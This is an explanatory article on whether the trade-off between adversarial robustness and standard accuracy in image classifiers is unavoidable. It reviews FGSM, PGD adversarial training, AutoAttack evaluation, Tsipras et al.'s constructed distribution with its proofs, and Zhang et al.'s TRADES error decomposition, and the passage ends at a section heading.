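# Is the Trade-off Between Adversarial Robustness and Accuracy Unavoidable?

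## What the trade-off is and what "unavoidable" would mean

Classifiers trained to resist small, deliberately chosen changes to their inputs usually make more mistakes on unchanged inputs. This is the trade-off between adversarial robustness and accuracy. A classifier is a function, in this literature nearly always a neural network, that assigns one label from a fixed list to an input such as a photograph. Researchers agree that the early robust networks lost accuracy on unchanged inputs, but they disagree about why, and so about whether better networks, more data or better training could prevent the loss.

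### Adversarial examples

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for a test image with a change that is too small to see but alters a network's prediction. In the best-known case, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values in a photograph of a panda by 0.007, the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. The prediction of GoogLeNet, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changed from "panda" to "gibbon" (reproduced in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, 2019). The panda is still the standard example, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) opens with one.

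The shifts were not random. For each pixel value, Goodfellow and colleagues computed whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's loss $L$ (the penalty for wrong answers that training minimises), and moved it in that direction:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L)$$

They explain why such a small change is enough by looking at the weighted sum, the basic operation inside a network. Suppose an input has $n$ values and the weights have average size $m$. Shifting every value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by $\varepsilon m n$. The total change grows with the number of values, even though no single value moves by more than $\varepsilon$. Random noise of the same size has far less effect because its contributions to the sum cancel out on average.

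### Standard error and robust error

Write $f$ for a classifier and $(x, y)$ for an input with its correct label, drawn at random from the task's data distribution. The standard error is the probability of a wrong label on the unchanged input. The robust error is the probability that at least one allowed perturbation $\delta$ leads to a wrong label:

$$R_{\text{std}}(f) = \Pr[f(x) \neq y], \qquad R_{\text{rob}}(f) = \Pr[f(x+\delta) \neq y \text{ for some } \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon]$$

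Standard (or clean) accuracy and robust accuracy are one minus the standard error and the robust error, respectively. The robust error is never below the standard error, because an attacker can always leave the input unchanged. The two errors are equal at $\varepsilon = 0$, as Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) note in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*.

The perturbation set is the collection of changes the attacker may make, usually all changes up to a radius $\varepsilon$ in some norm. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel value, so an ℓ∞ attacker can change every pixel, but only slightly. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, the square root of the summed squares, and an ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation in a few pixels. Radii in different norms are not directly comparable. For example, a 32×32 colour image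 has 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1, and changing each by 0.031 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1.7, more than three times the ℓ2 radius of 0.5 that researchers often test on such images.

These sets are a rough mathematical stand-in for changes that leave the picture looking the same. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) says that the right set depends on the domain, and mentions rotations, translations and smooth deformations as alternatives. Any claim that the trade-off is unavoidable is therefore about a particular perturbation set at a particular radius.

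The Bayes classifier picks the most probable label for each input, and no classifier has a lower standard error. This definition ignores neighbouring inputs, so the classifier is not guaranteed to be robust. It also doesn't specify a label for inputs that never occur, so several classifiers can share the lowest standard error but behave differently under attack.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights $\theta$ to make the average loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training uses the worst perturbation found for each example in place of the example itself. Goodfellow and colleagues already trained on a mixture of clean images and single-step perturbations. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form, a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

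$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner maximum, which is the attack, by projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point within the allowed region around the image and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If a step leaves the region, PGD moves the point back to the nearest allowed one before the next step. For CIFAR-10, a collection of 32×32 colour photographs in ten classes, they took seven steps of size 2 within an ℓ∞ radius of 8, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The training algorithm then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images, and computes new perturbations for the next batch against the updated network.

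PGD is not guaranteed to find the true maximum, since the loss of a deep network has many local peaks. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting PGD 100,000 times around individual test images. The peaks it found were far apart but had nearly equal loss, so the researchers conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better.

The objective has no separate term for unchanged images, but it still limits the loss on them, because the worst-case loss is at least as large as the loss at $\delta = 0$. However, the weights that minimise the worst-case loss need not minimise the ordinary loss, so accuracy on unchanged images may be lower.

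### Why robust accuracy depends on the attack

Standard accuracy is easy to measure. Robust accuracy is harder because it covers every allowed perturbation, and nobody can try them all. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images on which it fails. An attack can miss a perturbation that would cause an error, so measured robust accuracy is an upper estimate. The overestimate can be large. Zhang and colleagues attacked one of their own CIFAR-10 networks with several methods and measured robust accuracies from 56.43%, under PGD with 1,000 steps, to 81.58%.

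*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes failures of PGD to its fixed step size and its usual loss function, cross-entropy. When a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying a network's outputs by a large constant causes this without changing any of its decisions.

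Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that automatically take smaller steps when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that doesn't change when the network's outputs are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts toward a network's robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. They ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks without random components. For all but one, it found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the difference exceeded 10 percentage points.

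Such errors can make a network seem to avoid the trade-off by overstating its robustness. Six of those networks, all for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, had standard accuracy above 90%, and their papers reported robust accuracy as high as 68.7%. Under AutoAttack, each network's robust accuracy fell by at least 15 percentage points, and the highest was 36.45%.

AutoAttack has since become a common test of robustness. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, uses it to score more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). However, AutoAttack gives only an upper estimate of robust accuracy. Croce and Hein present it as a minimal test, and Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, caution that it need not reflect true robustness. For a few networks, a mathematical proof also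 gives a lower bound. One network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, has a verified robust accuracy of at least 93.32% and scores 93.96% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures.

### The early figures

The evidence for the trade-off comes mostly from CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.031 (about 8/255). Zhang and colleagues measured 95.29% standard accuracy for an ordinarily trained wide residual network, a common image architecture. They report 87.30% standard and 47.04% robust accuracy for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. The ordinary network would probably lose all its accuracy under attack, since Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) found in a similar measurement in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that their own standard network fell from 93.81% to 0%.

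| CIFAR-10 network (historical figures, 2017–2020) | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, Zhang and colleagues | 95.29% | not given | none |
| Standard, Yang and colleagues | 93.81% | 0.00% | PGD, 10 steps |
| Adversarially trained by Mądry and colleagues, as given by Zhang and colleagues | 87.30% | 47.04% | PGD, 20 steps |
| Adversarially trained by Mądry and colleagues, as tested by Croce and Hein | 87.14% | 44.04% | AutoAttack |

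The clean-accuracy gap is the standard accuracy of the best standard model minus that of a robust model on the same task. On these numbers, it is 8 points, but it varies somewhat between training runs. When Zhang and colleagues retrained a network using Mądry and colleagues' method, with the same architecture as their standard network, it reached 85.49%, which makes the gap nearly 10 points. The table shows early results, and later robust networks score higher on both measures.

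Even in those years, the effect of robust training on standard accuracy depended on the task and the perturbation set. On MNIST, the standard accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network fell only from 99.2% to 98.8%, although the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.3. Goodfellow and colleagues had even found that adversarial training cut their MNIST network's test error from 0.94% to 0.84%. The norm also matters. Against ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.5, the best CIFAR-10 network that Croce and Hein tested had 91.08% standard accuracy and 72.91% robust accuracy.

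### Three claims under one word

People who call this pattern a trade-off may be making any of the following claims:

- No classifier at all has both the lowest possible standard error and the lowest possible robust error for the task.
- No classifier in some restricted hypothesis class, such as linear functions or networks of a given size, has both.
- A given training procedure, run on a finite amount of data, does not find a classifier that has both.

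The trade-off is "inherent" to the task only if no classifier can avoid it. The data distribution and the perturbation set determine whether this is the case.

A task with two inputs can produce a trade-off. Suppose input A occurs 60% of the time and has the label "plus", input B occurs 40% of the time and has the label "minus", and the distance between them is less than $\varepsilon$. The Bayes classifier labels both correctly, so its standard error is 0. An attacker can turn A into B and B into A, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "plus" has a standard error of 40% and a robust error of 40%, and no classifier has a lower robust error. More data or a bigger network would not help. If A and B are instead more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the regions that the attacker can reach from each do not overlap, and a single classifier can bring both errors to zero.

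A classifier's standard error never exceeds its robust error, so a classifier with zero robust error also has zero standard error and is optimal on both measures. To prove that a trade-off is inherent, one must therefore show that every classifier, however complicated, is vulnerable to attack on some fraction of the data.

A conflict within a hypothesis class is weaker. Mądry and colleagues illustrate it with points that a straight line separates perfectly. When each point is surrounded by a square representing its ℓ∞ perturbations, no straight line separates the squares, but a more winding boundary does. Greater capacity, meaning a richer set of functions for the model to choose from, resolves this kind of conflict.

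Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that, by the universal approximation theorem, a large enough network can represent a function that resists perturbation, but the theorem does not guarantee that a training algorithm will find it. The early CIFAR-10 figures describe particular networks that particular procedures produced from one training set. No number of such results can prove that the trade-off is inherent, because a better classifier may exist that nobody has found. A single network with excellent standard and robust accuracy, however, would come close to refuting an inherent trade-off on CIFAR-10.

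Tsipras and colleagues argue that the trade-off is inherent, and they construct a distribution on which no classifier is both very accurate and robust. Zhang and colleagues also construct an example of an inherent trade-off, but the results of their training method, TRADES, concern the classifiers that training finds. Later proofs for overlapping classes also cover all classifiers. One objection to these proofs is that an attack may change an input's true class, in which case they may not describe a real trade-off. Yang and colleagues argue that image benchmarks have no inherent trade-off because their classes are far enough apart.

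*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (2019) and Mądry and colleagues' experiments with small networks concern the hypothesis class. Arguments from scarce data or poor generalisation concern training, as does Dong and colleagues' finding that the trade-off is prominent only when the training set contains low-quality examples. Results from newer and larger models bear on both capacity and training, since any part of the gap that disappears as networks and datasets grow was never inherent.

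## Tsipras et al.: a distribution on which no classifier is both accurate and robust

Tsipras and colleagues constructed a two-class distribution simple enough to analyse by hand and proved that it has an inherent trade-off. The proof does not establish that photographs behave the same way, and the paper's evidence for that is much weaker.

### The distribution

Each example has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and $d+1$ numerical features:

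$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad\quad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1)$$

The first feature equals the label with probability $p \ge 1/2$. The other $d$ features are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1. Since $\eta$ is small, each of these weak features is only slightly correlated with the label.

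Suppose $d = 10{,}000$, $\eta = 0.03$ and $p = 0.95$. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time, while one that uses only the sign of a single weak feature is right 51.2% of the time.

Averaging the weak features works far better, because their random variation mostly cancels out. The average still has mean $0.03y$, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.01$. The mean is three standard deviations from zero, so the average has the correct sign 99.87% of the time.

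Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to $\varepsilon = 2\eta = 0.06$, an ℓ∞ attack. The attacker subtracts $0.06y$ from each weak feature, which moves the mean of their average from $0.03y$ to $-0.03y$. The average now has the wrong sign 99.87% of the time, so the averaging classifier's accuracy falls to 0.13%. But the attacker can't flip the sign of the first feature, because a change of 0.06 only moves 1 to 0.94. A classifier that uses only that sign is still right 95% of the time.

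With these numbers, the Bayes classifier combines the two sources of evidence by taking the sign of the sum of the average and $0.0049\,x_1$. Its output therefore matches the sign of the average unless the average is very close to zero. The first feature corrects the output in a few borderline cases, but its weight is too small to stop the attack.

| Classifier ($d = 10{,}000$, $\eta = 0.03$, $p = 0.95$) | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under the attack, $\varepsilon = 0.06$ |
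|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
| Bayes classifier | 99.95% | 0.6% |
| First feature only | 95% | 95% |

The attack works because many tiny shifts in the same direction add up, as Goodfellow and colleagues explained for weighted sums in general. The attack radius can also be smaller when there are more features, because the averaging classifier is more than 99% accurate whenever $\eta$ is at least $3/\sqrt{d}$. With a million weak features, $\eta$ could be 0.003, and a radius of 0.006 would be enough.

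Tsipras and colleagues call $x_1$ a robust feature and the weak features non-robust. Both kinds predict the label on unchanged inputs, but only the robust feature still predicts it under attack. Which features are robust depends on the perturbation set. An ℓ2 attacker with radius 1 reverses the roles in this example. The attacker can use the whole budget to set the first feature to zero, which erases its information. If the attacker instead spreads the same budget over the 10,000 weak features, their average moves by only 0.01, and the averaging classifier still has an accuracy of 97.7%.

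### The proof for every classifier

The table covers only three classifiers, and one might hope that a cleverer one does well in both columns. Theorem 2.1 rules this out. Let $\delta$ now stand for an error rate instead of a perturbation. If a classifier has standard accuracy of at least $1-\delta$, then its robust accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks of radius $\varepsilon \ge 2\eta$ is at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

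The proof needs only the attack above, which subtracts $2\eta y$ from every weak feature. This moves their mean from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$ and leaves everything else about their distribution unchanged. The weak features then have exactly the distribution they would have in an unperturbed example of the other class.

Take any classifier and divide the unchanged inputs into two groups. In the first group, which has probability $p$, the first feature agrees with the label. In the second, which has probability $1-p$, it disagrees. Write $a$ for the classifier's error rate in the agreeing group and $b$ for its error rate in the disagreeing group. Its standard error is then

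$$p\,a + (1-p)\,b \;\le\; \delta$$

Next, consider an attacked input with label +1 whose first feature is also +1. Its weak features now look like those of class −1. Statistically, it is indistinguishable from an unchanged input with label −1 and a misleading first feature. The classifier has to treat the two alike. If it answers +1, it is right about the attacked input but would be wrong about the unchanged one. Its accuracy on attacked inputs with an agreeing first feature is therefore $b$, its error rate on unchanged inputs with a disagreeing one. (This holds after averaging over the two labels, which are equally likely.) By the same reasoning, its accuracy on attacked inputs with a disagreeing first feature is $a$. Its total accuracy under the attack is

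$$p\,b + (1-p)\,a$$

The last step compares this with the standard error. Multiplying the standard error by $p/(1-p)$ gives $p\,b + \frac{p^2}{1-p}\,a$. The terms in $b$ are identical. The coefficient of $a$ is at least as large as before, because $p \ge 1/2$ implies $p^2/(1-p) \ge 1-p$. Hence

$$p\,b + (1-p)\,a \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\big(p\,a + (1-p)\,b\big) \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

Robust accuracy cannot be higher than accuracy under one particular attack, so the same bound applies to it.

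With $p = 0.95$, the factor $p/(1-p)$ is 19. A classifier with 95% standard accuracy therefore has at most 95% robust accuracy, and a classifier that uses only the first feature achieves this. Each additional percentage point of standard accuracy lowers the bound by 19 points, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy.

The number 19 comes from the ratio of 95% to 5%. To score above 95%, a classifier must get some of the inputs with misleading first features right, so it must follow the weak features when they conflict with the first. Only 5% of unchanged inputs have a misleading first feature. After the attack, the weak features conflict with the first feature in the 95% of inputs where the first feature is correct, and following the weak features is then a mistake. For every input the classifier gains on unchanged data, it can therefore lose 19 under attack.

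Choosing robustness instead lowers standard accuracy by only about 5 points, from nearly 100% to 95%, and gives 95% robust accuracy.

### What the proof needs

The first requirement is that $p$ is below 1. If the first feature were always correct, a classifier could use it alone and reach 100% standard and robust accuracy, as long as the attack radius was below 1. The conflict exists because the first feature is sometimes wrong and only the non-robust features can correct it. If $p$ is close to 1, the conflict still exists but is small. With $p = 0.999$, the robust classifier loses at most 0.1 percentage points of standard accuracy.

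The second requirement is that $\varepsilon$ is at least $2\eta$. The weak features have means of $+\eta$ in one class and $-\eta$ in the other, so shifting them by $2\eta$ turns one class's distribution into the other's. If $\varepsilon$ is smaller, the attacker cannot make the distributions match exactly, and the proof does not apply.

This makes a large difference in the worked example. Consider a classifier that follows the average of the weak features when that average is more than 0.015 from zero and otherwise follows the first feature. Its standard accuracy is 99.67%. The theorem limits its robust accuracy to about 6% against an attack of radius 0.06, but against an attack of radius 0.03, its robust accuracy is 89%. The smaller attack pushes the average towards zero, where the classifier follows the first feature instead, but usually can't push the average more than 0.015 onto the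 wrong side.

Some trade-off remains at the smaller radius. When $\varepsilon = \eta$, an attacker can centre the weak features of both classes on zero, so they contain no information about the label. No classifier can then have robust accuracy above 95%. But a classifier can now have both near-perfect standard accuracy and meaningful robustness.

The contrast between a robust classifier and an accurate one also requires $\varepsilon < 1$, although Theorem 2.1 itself doesn't. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the attacker can erase the first feature too, so no classifier does better than guessing under attack.

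The proof applies to any classifier, whether a linear function or a deep network, because it uses only the probabilities of each answer in four situations (two values of the first feature and two distributions of the weak features). The theorem also holds with unlimited data, when the classifier's designer knows the distribution perfectly. Tsipras et al. contrast this with a setting studied by Schmidt et al. (2018), where robust learning needs many more examples but does not reduce accuracy once there are enough of them.

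### The separate theorem about linear classifiers

Theorem 2.1 leaves open which classifier training will find. A 95% robust classifier exists on this distribution, and ordinary training might conceivably find it. Theorem 2.2 addresses this question for soft-margin support vector machines.

A support vector machine is a linear classifier, so it answers with the sign of a weighted sum $w^\top x$. Training minimises the hinge loss, $\max(0,\, 1 - y\,w^\top x)$, which is zero only when an example is on the correct side of the boundary by a sufficient margin. It also adds a penalty for large weights. Tsipras and colleagues assume that the penalty is tuned so that the weights have Euclidean length 1, that $\eta \ge 4/\sqrt{d}$ and that $p \le 0.975$. They then prove two things:

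- Ordinary training gives a classifier with standard accuracy above 99% and robust accuracy below 1% at $\varepsilon \ge 2\eta$.
- Adversarial training gives a classifier that uses only the first feature. Its standard and robust accuracy are both $p$, for any attack radius below 1.

Under ordinary training, the best solution gives the weak features equal weights because they all have the same distribution. One can then replace them with a single feature, their sum divided by $\sqrt{d}$, which has mean $4y$ and standard deviation 1 when $\eta = 4/\sqrt{d}$. The first feature is wrong at least 2.5% of the time, so a classifier that gives the combined feature less weight than the first has an expected hinge loss of more than 0.0004. A classifier that ignores the first feature has a lower loss than that. The best solution therefore gives the combined feature at least as much weight as the first.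 Since the combined feature is nearly always far from zero, it determines more than 99% of the answers, and an attacker can control those answers by reversing it.

In adversarial training, the worst attack lowers the score $y\,w^\top x$ by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. Each unit of weight on a weak feature raises the score by $\eta$ on average but lets the attack lower it by $\varepsilon$, which is at least $2\eta$. Putting weight on weak features therefore lowers the average score under attack, so the best solution gives them zero weight.

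Both parts concern the loss over the whole distribution, so Theorem 2.2 also holds with unlimited data. Tsipras and colleagues chose the support vector machine and the constant 0.975 for convenience, and they expect the argument to apply to similar methods such as logistic regression.

Only Theorem 2.2 is restricted to linear classifiers, though it is easy to think the whole result is, because the Bayes classifier for this distribution is linear. *Adversarially Robust Low Dimensional Representations* (2019) cites Tsipras et al. in connection with a Gaussian model whose Bayes classifier is linear, and uses that model to develop a method that keeps only directions in which the classes vary little and remain well apart. Yang and colleagues reject the view that the trade-off is inherent in image data, but they describe Theorem 2.1 as covering any classifier.

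### Experiments on real images

The theory would explain the accuracy loss in practice if real images also contained weak, non-robust features that a classifier needs for its last few points of accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues offer several kinds of evidence that real images do.

Tsipras et al. first measured how the loss of accuracy depends on the attack radius. The table gives results for a residual network on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attacks. Each cell shows standard accuracy, then robust accuracy. Robust accuracy was measured with PGD, so it is an upper estimate. "Half and half" means that each training batch mixed unchanged and perturbed images.

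| Radius | Standard training | Half and half | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.20% / 0.99% | 90.13% / 69.10% | 89.64% / 69.92% |
| 4/255 | 92.20% / 0.08% | 88.27% / 55.60% | 86.54% / 57.79% |
| 8/255 | 92.20% / 0.00% | 84.72% / 37.56% | 79.57% / 41.93% |

Standard accuracy fell steadily as the radius grew. The mixed batches tested whether the loss arises merely because adversarial training never uses unchanged images. At 8/255, mixing them in recovered about 5 points of standard accuracy but lowered robust accuracy by more than 4 points. On MNIST, the loss appeared only at larger radii. A network trained against attacks of radius 0.1 had 99.36% standard accuracy, compared with 99.31% for the ordinary network, but one trained at radius 0.3 had 97.37%. In some experiments with small training sets, adversarial training raised standard accuracy.

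These measurements are compatible with the theory, but larger radii could also have produced them simply by making training harder. On the constructed distribution, the best robust classifier loses no accuracy under attack, whereas the CIFAR-10 network trained at 8/255 fell from 79.57% to 41.93%. The theory might explain why robust networks have lower standard accuracy, but it doesn't explain why their accuracy falls so much further under attack.

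In a second experiment, Tsipras and colleagues looked for the proposed mechanism directly. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens in MNIST, with one weight for each of the 784 pixels and an attack radius of $\varepsilon = 0.2$. For a linear classifier, a pixel helps under attack roughly when its correlation with the label is at least $\varepsilon$. The same comparison decides the adversarial part of Theorem 2.2. Consistent with this, ordinary training gave weight even to pixels very weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation fell below a certain threshold.

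On the training images, the ordinary classifier had 98.38% standard accuracy and 13.69% robust accuracy, and the adversarially trained classifier had 94.05% and 76.05%. The published test figures for the adversarially trained classifier cannot be right, because its robust accuracy (74.65%) is higher than its standard accuracy (70.05%).

Tsipras et al. also used ordinary training on only the pixels most correlated with the label. Beyond a certain number of pixels, adding each further group raised standard accuracy and lowered robustness. With few pixels, the classifier was more robust than the adversarially trained one. This fits the idea that robustness depends on which features a classifier uses, and shows that adversarial training is not the only way to discard features weakly correlated with the label.

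The experiment is good evidence that the mechanism operates in linear classifiers, but poor evidence for an inherent trade-off on MNIST. At the same radius of 0.2, the paper's adversarially trained non-linear convolutional network had 98.99% standard accuracy and 92.86% robust accuracy on all ten digits. That task is harder than separating fives from sevens, yet the network did better on both measures than the robust linear classifier. Most of the conflict in the linear experiment must therefore come from using only linear functions. Tsipras and colleagues also point out that some of the weak correlations may be accidents of a finite training set, just as a series of fair coin tosses rarely gives exactly equal numbers of heads and tails.

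### What robust networks look at

The third kind of evidence is visual. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels indicates which small changes to an image would affect the prediction most. Tsipras and colleagues plotted these gradients for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with classes merged into a few broad groups. The plots looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks they followed edges and other parts of the object that a person would recognise, even with no processing beyond scaling and clipping the values.

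They then ran attacks with radii much larger than those used in training, eight times larger for ℓ∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. The perturbed images for ordinary networks still looked like noisy copies of the originals, while those for robust networks often looked like members of another class. Blending one of these images with its original gave a fairly smooth transition between the two classes. Researchers had previously obtained such transitions mainly from generative models, which are trained to produce images.

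Tsipras and colleagues explain this by noting that people ignore small pixel changes, so a network trained to ignore them too should use features closer to those people use. They call the gradient experiments exploratory. The pictures support the claim that robust and ordinary networks rely on different features. They don't support the paper's other claim, that the features robust networks discard are necessary for the highest accuracy, because a network could rely on recognisable shapes and still make very few mistakes.

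People seem to be a counterexample, since they recognise objects accurately and small perturbations do not fool them. Tsipras and colleagues reply that nobody has shown human vision to be both perfectly accurate and robust on these datasets. People make errors on image benchmarks, and networks make fewer on some tasks. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that networks may do better on those tasks by using brittle features that people ignore, in which case a robust network would lose that advantage. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

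Several of the same researchers soon returned to non-robust features. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, part of a 2019 exchange in the online journal Distill, they discuss later experiments in which they obtained robust models by altering only the dataset. They conclude that adversarial vulnerability depends at least partly on the data, and caution that a dataset may contain useful non-robust features that a particular model never learns.

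### How strongly the paper states its claim

The paper's title says only that robustness "may" be at odds with accuracy, but parts of the text make stronger claims. In the abstract of the version published in 2019 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, Tsipras and colleagues write that "there exists an inherent tension" between robustness and standard generalisation, meaning performance on new, unchanged inputs. In the body of that version, they write that the accuracy loss seen in practice is not an artefact of their training methods but "in fact is" an inevitable consequence of the two different goals.

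In the final preprint, Tsipras and colleagues weakened that second statement to say that the loss "may in fact be" an inevitable consequence. But they kept "there exists" in the abstract and changed "a trade-off" in the conference version's introduction to "an inherent trade-off".

The theorem justifies the strong wording for the constructed distribution. For real data, the paper argues from the simplicity of the example, which "suggests that it is quite prevalent". This inference is weak, because equally simple distributions have no trade-off, including this one when $p = 1$. The final preprint's conclusion that the analysis "potentially explains" the loss of accuracy under adversarial training is closer to what the evidence supports.

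This result explains the loss of accuracy on photographs only if photographs resemble the constructed distribution and an attack that imitates the other class leaves the input's true class unchanged. Yang and colleagues dispute the resemblance.

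## Zhang et al.: splitting robust error in two, and the TRADES method

Zhang and colleagues split the robust error into two parts and designed a training method, TRADES, with a setting that controls how much weight each part gets. They also constructed their own example of an inherent trade-off, which is their only theoretical result that shows accuracy and robustness in conflict. The split and the two theorems behind TRADES hold even for tasks with no trade-off.

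### Standard error plus boundary error

An attacker with radius $\varepsilon$ can get a wrong label for an input in two situations:

- The classifier mislabels the unchanged input, so the attacker has nothing to do.
- The classifier labels the unchanged input correctly but gives a different label to some point within $\varepsilon$ of it.

Every vulnerable input is in exactly one of these situations, so the probabilities add up:

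$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{std}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f)$$

The first term is the standard error, which Zhang and colleagues call the natural error. The second is the boundary error, the probability that an input is on the correct side of the decision boundary but within $\varepsilon$ of it.

On the distribution that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, the classifier that averages the weak features has a standard error of 0.13% and a boundary error of 99.74%. The classifier that uses only the first feature has a standard error of 5% and no boundary error.

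The identity holds for every classifier and every distribution, so it doesn't by itself imply that the two terms conflict. Both can be zero at once, for example when the classes are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart. The opening illustration in Zhang et al. shows two boundaries that both separate the training points perfectly, but one stays farther from the points and so has a lower robust error. A conflict exists only if every classifier that minimises the sum has a higher standard error than the Bayes classifier.

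### The striped example

Zhang and colleagues show that such a conflict is possible with an example in which inputs are spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1. They divide the interval into bands of width $\varepsilon$, the attack radius, and label the bands alternately −1 and +1, starting with −1.

The Bayes classifier follows the bands and makes no mistakes on unchanged inputs. But every point in a band of width $\varepsilon$ is within $\varepsilon$ of a neighbouring band, so an attacker can change every answer. The robust error is 100%, all of it boundary error. A classifier that always answers +1 has no boundary to cross, so its robust error equals its standard error, which is 50%. No classifier has a lower robust error.

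This is an inherent trade-off, but it depends on how narrow the bands are. Suppose instead that the bands have width $w$ and the attacker has some other radius $\varepsilon$. (The calculations below ignore the two ends of the interval, which matter little when there are many bands.)

The Bayes classifier is vulnerable at points within $\varepsilon$ of an edge. Each band has two edges, so these points take up $2\varepsilon$ of its width $w$, and the robust error is $2\varepsilon/w$. It reaches 100% when $\varepsilon = w/2$.

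One way to reduce the boundary error is to merge a band into its neighbours by giving it their label. The classifier is then wrong on the whole band, which adds $w$ to the natural error. But two edges disappear, and each had a vulnerable strip of width $\varepsilon$ on both sides, so merging removes $4\varepsilon$ of boundary error. Merging therefore lowers the robust error only if $\varepsilon$ is greater than $w/4$.

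Below that threshold, no classifier has a lower robust error than the Bayes classifier. Each point within $2\varepsilon$ to the left of an edge has the opposite label from the point $2\varepsilon$ to its right, and the attacker can move both to their midpoint. The classifier has to give the midpoint one label, so it is wrong about at least one point in each pair. Every edge therefore adds at least $2\varepsilon$ to the robust error. When $\varepsilon$ is at most $w/4$, the pairs for different edges do not overlap, so the total is at least $2\varepsilon/w$, which the Bayes classifier achieves.

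Above the threshold, one can pair the right half of each band with the left half of the next. These pairs cover all the points, so at least half of the points are vulnerable for any classifier, and exactly half are for a constant classifier.

| Attack radius | Bayes classifier, standard / robust error | Constant classifier, standard / robust error | Trade-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1w$ | 0% / 20% | 50% / 50% | no |
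| $0.25w$ | 0% / 50% | 50% / 50% | no |
| $0.3w$ | 0% / 60% | 50% / 50% | yes |
| $w$, the published example | 0% / 100% | 50% / 50% | yes |

When classes touch, every classifier therefore has some robust error at any radius, but there need not be a trade-off. At a radius of $0.1w$, no classifier has a robust accuracy above 80%, and the Bayes classifier reaches 80% without losing any standard accuracy. Low robust accuracy alone is thus not evidence of a trade-off. In the published example, the radius is four times the threshold, and the attacker moves inputs into bands where the other label is always correct. A classifier that changes its answer there is arguably not making a mistake.

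An appendix to the paper gives another lower bound on robust error, but this bound does not imply a trade-off with accuracy. It applies to inputs whose features are drawn independently from a family of symmetric distributions that includes the Gaussian, and to classifiers that assign each label half the time. For small $\varepsilon$, the share of inputs within $\varepsilon$ of the decision boundary grows at least in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and a flat boundary through Gaussian data achieves the minimum. If such a boundary also separates the true classes, the classifier that uses it makes no standard errors and has as little data near its boundary as any classifier of this kind.

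Two later papers describe geometrically what happens when bands merge. In *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, Bungert, García Trillos and Murray (2021) prove that for two-class tasks the robust error equals the standard error plus $\varepsilon$ times a kind of perimeter, which measures how much correctly labelled data lies close to the boundary. A short boundary that avoids crowded regions therefore helps robustness, and merging bands shortens the boundary. Whether merging them reduces accuracy depends on whether the Bayes classifier's boundary is already as short as it can usefully be.

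In the striped example, the label changes abruptly at each edge, and the best boundary stays in place until the radius reaches $w/4$. For smoothly overlapping classes on a line, by contrast, García Trillos and Murray (2020) prove in *Adversarial Classification* that, under mild assumptions and for small radii, one can find the most robust classifier by moving the Bayes boundary points gradually as $\varepsilon$ grows. Each point generally moves towards the side with less data. Any such move raises the standard error, so a trade-off can begin at the smallest radius. The increase is tiny at first because the standard error is at its minimum where the move starts.

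### The two theorems about surrogate losses

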